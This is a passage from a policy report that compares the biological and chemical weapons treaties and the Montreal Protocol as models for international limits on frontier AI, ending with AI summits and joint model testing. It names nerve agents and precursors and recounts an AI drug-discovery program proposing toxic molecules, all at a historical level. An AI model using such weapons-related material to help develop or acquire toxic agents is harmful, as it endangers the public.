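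Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw chambers for testing explosions and far more fermenting capacity than the stated work needed, but their hosts denied any weapons work. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the following year that the programme existed. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits ended within a few years, and Russia never opened its military laboratories to the visitors.

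An accident had produced evidence of the programme much earlier, but outsiders disagreed about what had happened. In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city. When Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation in the United States in 1988, several independent scientists who heard them found it plausible but wanted more evidence.

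Some of those scientists got into the city in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reconstructs the outbreak from a list of 68 dead that the government had drawn up to compensate families, the gravestones in a separate part of a cemetery, and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. The researchers also asked relatives where each victim had been during the day in the first week of April.

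Of the 66 patients with known daytime locations, 57 had spent their days in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes inside the strip, starting on Monday 2 April. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages further out along the same line, up to 50 km away. Airport records showed that the wind blew along that line for most of 2 April, but in fewer than 2% of readings during the rest of the month. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days after 2 April.

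The victims were in a straight line downwind of a laboratory, a pattern that meat from a market would not explain. Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax spores had escaped from Compound 19 that Monday, and estimated that the cloud contained between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores. At least 66 people died. The researchers could not establish what had caused the release. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy chief of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system.

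The study shows what outsiders can prove with public evidence, but they needed permission to enter the city, and getting it took 13 years and a change of regime. In the meantime, other governments couldn't simply rely on American intelligence. In 1981 the United States also accused the Soviet Union of supplying a toxin known as "yellow rain" for use in South-East Asia, but Meselson and others later found that the yellow spots were probably bee droppings. The treaty gave other members no neutral investigator to tell them which accusation was right.

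### Why the United States rejected inspections

In 1995 members of the biological convention began negotiating a protocol that would add inspections to it. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, had reduced a 343-page draft full of disputed passages to a compromise of 218 pages. Under the compromise, members would declare some of their most relevant facilities, accept occasional visits to them, and allow investigations where another member suspected a violation. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the text and that no changes would fix it.

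Mahley's main objection was that there were too many places to watch. *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (International Information Programs, 2001) gives his estimate that thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of American facilities were relevant to the treaty. Almost any laboratory or plant that did biology on some scale could be diverted to weapons work, so the protocol would cover only an arbitrary selection, and inspectors would visit only a sample of those. Most visits would be to the countries with the most biotechnology, which he thought were the least likely to cheat.

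In a hypothetical example, 10,000 sites around the world could make a biological weapon, governments declare 500 of them, and inspectors visit 50 of the declared sites a year. A state that cheats at a site chosen at random faces a 0.5% chance of a visit there each year. If it chooses an undeclared site, the chance is zero. Mahley added that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have produced reliable information.

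He also feared what inspectors might learn by accident. The United States had the largest declared programme of defence against biological weapons, and details of it could help an attacker. Even the layout of a company's production line could reveal commercial secrets. Some delegations also wanted the protocol to abolish the export controls that Western countries apply to biological equipment.

Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that no other country opposed the protocol at that session. About 50 countries had backed finishing the talks, though the Acronym Institute reports suspicions that some did so to win easy political credit, since everyone expected the United States to refuse. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in the Clinton White House, said that administration would have "embraced" the protocol.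 The introduction to Mahley's testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), cites another witness, Leonard, who admitted that the text was imperfect but thought that completing it would make the United States safer.

Supporters of the protocol wanted it to make governments less sure they could get away with cheating. They never expected it to prove a country innocent. Its investigations on request could have reached undeclared sites, which might well have seriously hindered a programme the size of Biopreparat, but perhaps not a small one. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that the Pentagon had built a small germ plant in Nevada from equipment on open sale, partly to see whether anyone could detect it. Mahley was probably right that inspections could not verify the whole treaty, but that is a weaker argument for having no inspections at all. The alternatives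 the United States suggested, such as codes of ethics for scientists, could not have uncovered a secret state programme.

### The biological treaty in 2026

The members did not return to the subject in earnest until 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. Its draft would create one body to advise on new science and another to help poorer members with peaceful biology. The design discussed for the science body borrows from the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025). On verification, the draft mainly sets out what future discussions should cover. In September 2025, President Trump promised the UN General Assembly something far more ambitious, an AI system to verify compliance with the treaty.

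CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text by the end of August 2026. They have five working days, from 7 to 11 December, to settle the rest, according to the United Nations' *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session*. Any member can block the result. The Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" if the group fails.

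The UN secretary-general can separately send experts to investigate an alleged use of biological or chemical weapons. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports in *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) that Russia, China and 16 other countries asked in October for a review of the procedures, which have not changed since 1990. A review could bring the science up to date or give accused governments more control over investigations.

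### How chemical inspections work

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in April 1997, and all but a handful of states have joined. Like the biological treaty's ban on germs, its ban on toxic chemicals depends on what they are for, but it adds three lists, called schedules, that determine what companies have to declare and how closely inspectors look at them.

| Category | Example | Peaceful uses | Checks |
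|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Very few, mostly research and medicine | At most one tonne in total per country; regular inspections of the declared facilities |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Declaration above 1 kg to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical; inspections above ten times that |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plastics and pesticides | Declaration above 30 tonnes a year; inspections above 200 tonnes |
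| Other organic chemicals | Thousands of products | Most of the chemical industry | Declaration above 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes for some types; inspections above 200 tonnes |

Companies send their figures to a national office, which passes them to the OPCW in The Hague. Inspectors then visit selected sites, giving 48 hours' notice for Schedule 2 plants and five days' notice for Schedule 3 and other plants. They compare the equipment with what the company declared, look for pipes or storage tanks that the stated product doesn't require, and check whether the raw materials delivered match the goods shipped. They may also take samples. In a normal year they inspect about 240 of the roughly 5,000 industrial sites that qualify, so the average site has about a 5% chance of a visit, though they visit riskier plants more often.

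The negotiators worked hard to protect trade secrets, because a chemical company's profits can depend on a catalyst or a temperature. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements, and a company can keep sensitive documents at the plant for them to read there. The inspectors' instruments can identify nearly everything in a sample, but inspectors can run the software in a "blinded" mode that reports only chemicals relevant to the treaty. This lets them check a tank for sarin ingredients without learning the recipe for the product.

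Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member country, declared or not. The OPCW's governing council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The host may then use "managed access", which lets it cover equipment, log off computers, and have inspectors choose rooms at random if it doesn't want to open all of them. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it isn't hiding a violation.

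No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection in nearly 30 years. An accuser would have to reveal some of its intelligence, risk embarrassment if the inspectors found nothing, and expect to be challenged in return. The United States has also weakened the threat of these inspections. A 1998 law allows its president to refuse one on national security grounds, and the Senate's conditions for ratification forbid sending samples abroad for analysis.

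The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade rules gave countries and companies a reason to accept its other obligations. Since 2000, the convention has barred members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties. Members also need a certificate of peaceful use to export Schedule 3 chemicals to non-parties. In 1997 the American chemical industry warned the Senate that staying out of the convention could cost it as much as $600 million a year in exports. The industry had helped to design the inspections and test them at its own plants, and its support made it much harder for opponents to argue that the convention would ruin American business. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, five days before it came into force.

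### Destroyed stockpiles, Syria and Novichok

Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, and OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of all of it. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, 11 years after the treaty's last deadline. Some of this destruction would have happened without a treaty, because the weapons were old, leaky and unpopular with the people living near them, and Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stock in 1985. But without inspectors, neither Russia nor the United States would have had good evidence that the other was destroying its weapons.

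Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people, perhaps more than 1,400, in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta in August 2013. It joined that autumn, under threat of American air strikes and pressure from Russia, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some back. Its forces used sarin again in 2017 and repeatedly dropped cylinders of chlorine from helicopters. Chlorine is not on the convention's schedules because water companies and factories everywhere use it, but these attacks were still illegal because the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon.

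Assigning blame for the chemical attacks in Syria was harder politically than scientifically. At first, OPCW fact-finders could say only whether someone had used a chemical weapon. From 2015, a joint team with the United Nations could also assign blame, and it named both the Syrian government and the Islamic State group. Russia vetoed the team's renewal in the Security Council in 2017. In June 2018, OPCW members, none of which has a veto in that organisation, voted 82 to 24 to let it identify the attackers in Syria itself.

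The new team combined chemical analysis with witness interviews, flight records and the remains of munitions. In the sarin cases, impurities pointed to the Syrian government's production method. In 2023 the team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Russia and Syria rejected the finding, and two former OPCW inspectors had criticised the earlier investigation there. Members had already suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but this had little effect on a government fighting for survival. Inspectors got much better access only after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and the OPCW has since said that more than 100 sites may have been linked to his chemical programme.

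Novichok, a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret, exposed a different gap. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW certified the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile, someone used Novichok to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after handling a discarded bottle of the poison. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not say who had made it. Britain blamed Russia, largely on police and intelligence evidence. In 2020 the OPCW also confirmed a Novichok-type agent in samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia denies responsibility for both attacks.

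Inspectors had counted the chemical weapons Russia declared, and they had no reason to visit a laboratory they didn't know about that was making grams of poison. The Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov had revealed the Novichok programme in 1992, but members of the Chemical Weapons Convention didn't add Novichok agents to the treaty's Schedule 1 until 2019.

### How much the inspectors explain

Besides inspectors, the two treaties also differ in how easily the weapons they ban can be hidden. A militarily useful chemical arsenal weighs hundreds or thousands of tonnes, and the plants that make it need corrosion-resistant equipment. Because germs multiply, a state can keep a small starter culture in a freezer, grow what it needs in ordinary fermenters, and have no stockpile for anyone to find. The release in Sverdlovsk killed people up to 4 km away, and even the highest estimate of its weight is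 less than a gram.

Military value probably mattered even more in 1972. Armies had used poison gas on a huge scale and had units trained to fight with it, so they wanted proof before giving it up. Germ weapons, by contrast, are slow and unpredictable. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls them easy to create but hard to use, because they may infect the attacker. This explains why most countries gave them up without inspections, but not Biopreparat. The argument about infecting the attacker also applies poorly to anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person.

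The industries also differed in size and attitude. The chemical treaty has about 5,000 industrial sites to inspect worldwide, and Mahley thought the United States alone might have more biological sites than that. Chemical companies wanted to protect their exports and escape their association with poison gas. American drug companies opposed routine visits under the biological protocol. They had more to lose, because an inspector who took a few cells of a production strain could in principle grow the company's most valuable asset in another laboratory.

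Inspectors were not the only reason the chemical treaty succeeded, because governments also signed it at a favourable time, just after the Cold War. Counting attacks is a poor way to compare the two treaties. There have been far more known chemical attacks since 1997 than biological attacks since 1975, mostly because the Syrian government repeatedly used chlorine. The inspectors' clearest achievement was verifying the destruction of declared weapons. In Syria they also produced evidence that other governments could use, but they didn't stop the attacks.

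### Could the chemical model cover software and laboratories?

Parts of the Chemical Weapons Convention could work for AI. Its ban on purposes covers chlorine, and a similar ban would cover AI systems nobody has built yet. Large data centres are more like chemical plants than biological laboratories, because they are relatively few and hard to disguise. Owners could declare those above some level of compute. "Blinded" analysis might be the most useful idea to borrow. An inspector's program could examine a developer's records and report only whether a training run had exceeded a limit, without revealing the model or the data. Both sides would have to trust the program, which is harder than trusting an instrument they can test on a known sample.

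The schedules would transfer badly to AI. A chemical's formula is fixed, but AI models change so quickly that a list of dangerous ones would be out of date within months, and treaty members took 27 years to list Novichok. Software can also propose toxic chemicals faster than diplomats can list them. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues set a drug-discovery program to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it proposed 40,000 that it rated as highly toxic, including VX and other known nerve agents. The researchers didn't make any of them. Doing so would have required ingredients and a laboratory, to which the chemical treaty's controls would have applied.

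Biology offers a similar opportunity. AI can now help to design viruses that attack bacteria, as Lewis notes, but someone still has to obtain the DNA and grow the organism. Many laboratories buy their DNA from companies, and governments could require those companies to check the orders. This would be much easier than inspecting every computer that can run a design program, though laboratories with their own DNA-making machines could avoid the checks.

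Finished AI models are more like germs than chemicals, because small groups can copy them and run them in ordinary buildings. Routine inspections of declared sites would therefore miss much of the misuse, as they would have in biology. If a treaty relied on challenge inspections to catch the rest, states might not dare to request them. The INF Treaty avoided that problem by setting a yearly quota of short-notice visits, so requesting one was not an accusation.

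## The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from the sun's ultraviolet light. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, it restricts trade with non-parties, but it covers goods that people all over the world had at home. Every country has joined. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, says that 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances have gone out of use.

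### From a hypothesis to a treaty

General Motors found in 1929 that CFCs carried heat well, according to the OECD. Refrigerators at the time used gases such as ammonia, which could poison people if they leaked. CFCs were cheap, stable and almost harmless to breathe, and by the early 1970s manufacturers were also using them in spray cans and foam and to clean electronics.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that this stability made CFCs dangerous. CFCs last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule. That oxygen atom then bonds with a free oxygen atom, which leaves the chlorine able to react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules this way.

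The United States banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. The European Community, a major exporter, capped its production capacity, but at a level that let production grow. Other uses of CFCs kept expanding, and by the mid-1980s world production was back near its earlier peak. Meanwhile, the science seemed to be getting less alarming. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated eventual ozone loss at about 16% in 1979 and at only 2–4% in 1984.

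In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and exchange data but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station at Halley had been thinning sharply each spring, which none of the models had predicted. Before 1979 scientists had never recorded an ozone level below 220 Dobson units. The lowest reading of the year fell from 194 in 1979 to 124 in 1985, according to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum*.

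In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the protocol in Montreal. They acted on a plausible theory and a frightening observation, before anyone had shown that CFCs caused the ozone hole. Aircraft were still collecting the decisive measurements over Antarctica that month, and an international panel of scientists confirmed the link the following March.

### Cuts that governments could tighten

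The 1987 text required richer members to freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels in 1989, then cut it by a fifth from 1993 and by half from 1998. For halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, it required only a freeze. These measures would have slowed the build-up of chlorine without stopping it, so most of the treaty's benefit comes from what members added later.

| Meeting | Main change for richer members |
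|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | CFC phase-out moved forward to 1996; first limits on HCFCs, the interim substitutes |
| Montreal, 1997 | Licences for imports and exports |
| Montreal, 2007 | HCFC phase-out moved forward by ten years |
| Kigali, 2016 | Gradual cuts in HFCs, substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate |

Members need an amendment to limit a new chemical, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. They can cut a listed chemical faster through an "adjustment", which a two-thirds majority can pass and which binds every member, including those that voted against it. Members have always agreed by consensus, but the voting rule made it harder for one country to hold up the rest.

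Standing panels of experts supply the evidence for these decisions. One panel assesses the atmosphere and another the effects of ozone loss. A third, with many members from industry, assesses whether companies can replace a chemical in each of its uses, and at what cost. Engineers who had already removed CFCs from a factory could therefore tell governments that a deadline was realistic. Without their evidence, competitors might have claimed it was not.

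Poorer countries used few CFCs in 1987 but expected to need many more refrigerators. The protocol gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg per person a ten-year delay, and they had to stop using CFCs in 2010. China and India still refused to join without financial help. In 1990 the members set up what became the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching, such as re-equipping a refrigerator factory. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and poor countries have seven seats each on the fund's executive committee, and a decision needs a majority of both groups. WMO's *Expanding the Watch* explains that UN agencies, the World Bank and individual donor countries carry out the projects.

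*Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theory paper, argues that developing countries could have demanded more than they got, and that the ten-year delay made the agreement less stable. The second claim is plausible, because a country could spend the delay building CFC plants that it would later be reluctant to close. In the 1990s, smugglers also brought CFCs into the United States and Europe from countries where later deadlines meant they could still be made legally. But without the delay and the fund, China and India might not have joined.

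The fund is still running. In Kigali in November 2026, members agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027–2029, of which $360 million is new money and the rest is unspent from earlier years.

### Why staying out stopped paying

Cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States whatever other countries did. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that following the protocol would cost the country $21 billion in 1985 dollars. It put the benefits to Americans at $3,575 billion if other countries also complied, and at $1,363 billion if the United States made the same cuts alone.

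Nearly all of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths, many among people not yet born, so the figures depend heavily on how one values lives in the distant future. But even if the agency had overstated the benefits tenfold, acting alone would still have been worth more than six times its cost. The president's economic advisers also found that the benefits far exceeded the costs, which helped overcome opposition inside the Reagan administration.

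Other governments had less to gain. Many poorer countries had young, darker-skinned populations that were less prone to skin cancer, and these countries had more urgent uses for their money. Each country could hope to enjoy a healthier ozone layer while others paid for it. Production might also move to countries outside the treaty, a problem economists call leakage.

The protocol prohibited members from buying CFCs from non-parties, and later from selling CFCs to them. Members also stopped importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, and threatened to stop importing products made using CFCs, such as circuit boards. Non-parties were exempt if they could show they were following the rules. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, the market open to non-parties shrank with each new member, until the remaining countries had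 little choice but to join.

Scott Barrett built a simple model of this mechanism, which lecture slides from Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2021) reproduce. The table below applies the model to 11 countries, using invented numbers and leaving out leakage. Cutting CFCs costs a country 6 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 2. Each country gains 1 from trade with each of the others, and the ban ends trade between members and non-members.

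| Other countries that have joined | Join, no trade ban | Stay out, no trade ban | Join, with trade ban | Stay out, with trade ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | −14 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | −2 | 4 |
| 7 | 10 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 16 | 20 | 16 | 10 |

*Payoff to one country, depending on what the other ten do*

Without a trade ban, a country always gains 4 by staying out. Nobody joins, and everyone gets 0 when they could all have had 16. With the ban, a country does better to join once more than seven others have done so. In general, the tipping point is

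*z* = (*N* − 1)/2 + *k*/(2*g*)

where *z* is the number of other members, *N* the number of countries, *k* the net cost of joining (here 6 − 2 = 4) and *g* the value of trade with each country. The more valuable the trade, the sooner the balance tips. If trade is worth too little or the cuts cost too much, the tipping point lies beyond the number of countries that exist, and the ban can't bring about full membership.

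The table also shows why a trade ban can't start an agreement by itself. A country that joins when there are only four other members keeps its trade with those four and loses it with the other six. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) concludes that linking trade to a global public good produces, at best, a coordination game. Each country then wants to do what most of the others do, so somebody has to get the group past the tipping point. The protocol dealt with this by coming into force only when at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals had ratified it, so the first members formed a large bloc.

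South Korea is the usual example of the trade ban working. It had been expanding its CFC production but joined in 1992, largely to protect its exports of goods such as refrigerators. The fund probably mattered more for China and India, since both had large markets at home. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) credits the protocol's success to a combination that included credible sanctions and well-designed compliance rules. Members never had to use the trade ban against a large economy, so nobody knows how well it would have worked against one.

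Barrett is more doubtful about using trade restrictions elsewhere. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) warns that restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty may lack credibility and legitimacy. Few products contained CFCs, and members had an obvious reason to stop others from making what they had given up, but nearly everything a country sells causes some carbon emissions.

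### The CFC-11 that nobody had reported

By 2010 every member was supposed to have stopped making CFCs, apart from small exemptions. Scientists expected the concentration of CFC-11 in the air to fall steadily, even though old foam and refrigerators would keep leaking it for decades. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the fall had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, and concluded that new production was the likely cause. Their measurements in Hawaii suggested that the extra emissions came from eastern Asia.

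The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted foam makers in China and reported in July that 18 companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternative. The treaty's phase-out of HCFCs had made that alternative scarcer, which may have encouraged companies to use the banned CFC-11.

Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the source in 2019 with data from two island stations, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. When the wind came from a polluting region, the instruments recorded a spike in CFC-11. The researchers used weather models to trace where the air had been, then looked for the pattern of emissions that best explained all the spikes. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, which accounted for at least 40–60% of the global increase.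 They couldn't locate the rest because few stations were close enough to other industrial regions to detect it.

The Chinese government said the illegal production it had found was too small to explain these figures. It nevertheless inspected more than a thousand companies, closed illegal plants and tightened its control of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province sent a foam company's manager to prison for ten months. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their level before the rise, and much of the fall was in eastern China.

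The timing suggests that publicity and Chinese enforcement ended most of the cheating, although no other member imposed sanctions. China had little reason to protect the offenders, who were small private companies making cheap foam in violation of Chinese law. A government that had ordered the violation would have been harder to stop. The extra emissions had also gone on for about five years before anyone reported them, and the foam made in that time will leak for decades.

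The same method works only where there are instruments. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making refrigerants and a very strong greenhouse gas, still differ greatly from what governments report. At the November 2026 meeting, according to the Ozone Secretariat, members encouraged one another to share data on the gap but could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a warning from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing.

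### How well the ozone layer is recovering

If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to the 2022 scientific assessment cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. NASA now puts the Antarctic date in the 2070s. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

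The ozone hole of 2026 was the seventh largest in 48 years of measurements. The 2025 hole had been one of the smallest in decades. In 2026, an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica kept the air cold, which helps chlorine destroy ozone. NOAA (2026) says the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been as high as in 2000. The hole's size in a single year is therefore a poor measure of whether the treaty is working. The amount of chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere is a better measure, and it is falling.

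An exemption in the treaty is one cause of delay in the ozone layer's recovery. Companies may still use ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstocks, the ingredients for making other chemicals. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that governments assumed only 0.5% of these feedstocks would escape into the air. Actual emissions are higher. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstocks and debris from spacecraft could together set recovery back by up to a decade. That delay matters, but it is small compared with the damage the treaty prevented. In a 2009 NASA simulation of a world without the treaty, two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065.

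### Whether it is a good precedent for AI

The protocol appeals to people who want limits on AI because governments gave up a profitable, widely used technology. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes the single international AI laboratory mentioned earlier, cites it as a precedent and describes the replacement of CFCs with safer HFCs. HFCs later needed their own agreement because they warm the climate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is more cautious, saying that the protocol worked because scientists agreed on the risk, alternative technologies could be identified, and money addressed poorer countries' concerns, whereas AI moves faster and involves more kinds of actors.

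A small number of chemical companies made CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. Frontier AI and advanced chips also come from a small number of companies. But CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company expected to sell the substitutes, while the leading AI start-ups have no other business to fall back on. The CFC-11 episode also shows that a ban on a few large producers may leave small ones that are harder to find, and these more closely resemble people running downloaded models.

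In 1987, spray cans could use other gases instead of CFCs, but nobody was selling a good replacement for the CFCs in refrigerators. DuPont had cut back its research on one around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it when a treaty became likely. In January 1988, AT&T announced that it could clean circuit boards with a solvent made partly from orange peel instead of CFCs. Firm deadlines therefore led companies to develop some of the substitutes they needed to meet those deadlines. Limits on AI might similarly encourage companies to invest in safer designs or in narrow systems for particular jobs.

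A refrigerator that uses a different gas still keeps food cold, so its owner gives up almost nothing by switching. With frontier AI, however, the capability that makes a model dangerous is often the one that customers or armies want. A narrow system could replace a general one for designing drugs, but it would not satisfy a government that wants the most capable system available because its rival might have one. No state in 1987 thought that another would dominate it by making more CFCs. In Barrett's model, these differences make the net cost of joining (*k*) much higher for AI, so the trade at stake would have to be worth far more. Access to chips or large markets might be enough to persuade many countries to join, but probably not one that expects AI to decide the balance of power.

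Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol while estimates of ozone depletion were still changing and the cause of the ozone hole was unproven, so uncertainty about AI risk is a weak reason to wait. But a ground station had already recorded the damage, and any country could repeat the measurement. Nobody has an equivalent of the Dobson unit, which measures ozone, for the danger of losing control of an AI system. Training a model also doesn't release a gas that a neighbouring country can detect, though large data centres are hard to hide.

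Speed is another problem. The ozone layer could withstand the thirteen years between the hypothesis and the treaty, but AI is changing too fast for a similar delay. This makes the adjustment rule perhaps the most useful part of the protocol to copy. As training became more efficient, members could lower a compute threshold by a qualified vote on the advice of a technical panel, without ratifying a new treaty each time. But states would give up more control than they did over CFCs, and the most powerful ones might insist on a veto.

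An AI agreement would also need a way to loosen its limits. The Montreal Protocol had less need for one because few people want to resume using CFCs, whereas most proposals to limit AI expect the limits to end once developers know how to build the systems safely. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed eight earlier agreements on weapons and the environment, counting the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol as one, and found that none set out conditions for ending the whole treaty.

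## Summits, joint testing and United Nations bodies on AI

The Montreal Protocol grew out of a research convention and a series of scientific assessments, and governments have started to build something similar for AI. Since November 2023 they have held four large summits, linked ten AI institutes, backed two scientific assessments and negotiated one treaty. As of early December 2026, nearly all of this is voluntary.

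| Arrangement | Who takes part | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations, 2023–2026 | 28 countries and the EU at the first summit, more than 80 countries at the fourth | No |
| Company safety commitments, Seoul, 2024 | 20 developers | No, though California now requires similar safety frameworks by law |
| Network of AI institutes, 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | No |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signed by 20 countries and the EU | Not yet, because too few have ratified it |
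| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | 40 experts; all UN members | No |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders | No |
| Bridgetown call, November 2026 | The UN secretary-general and Barbados, addressing all states | No |

### Four summits

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Governments also agreed to support an international scientific report, and later did so. Britain and the United States announced their AI institutes and then set them up.

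At the Seoul summit in May 2024, a smaller group of governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes, and they did so six months later. Sixteen companies, later 20, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. About a dozen had published a framework by the end of 2025. Governments promised to work out common thresholds for severe risk but have not agreed on any. China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement.

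About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, while the British government said the declaration was too vague about global governance and did too little to address national security.

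In February 2026 more than 80 countries, this time including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi. Its commitments were voluntary, and much of the text was about spreading the benefits of AI. The summit declarations have therefore gained signatories while their safety commitments have weakened. The summits' most useful products have been the scientific report and the network of institutes, both of which continue between meetings.

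### How the institutes test together

A joint test lets institutes find out whether they reach the same conclusion about the same model. If they don't, governments can't safely rely on each other's results, and every country has to repeat the work.

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists them as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace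 of AI development. The new name also suits the American institute, which had dropped "safety" from its own six months earlier.

China is not a member, but the World Internet Conference report, written by a mainly Chinese group, also calls for countries to coordinate their evaluations so that the evidence is comparable.

In its first joint exercise, a pilot in November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested one model on two software platforms, Inspect from Britain and Moonshot from Singapore, and compared the methods. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise. Members measured how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. These exercises showed that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes",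 according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

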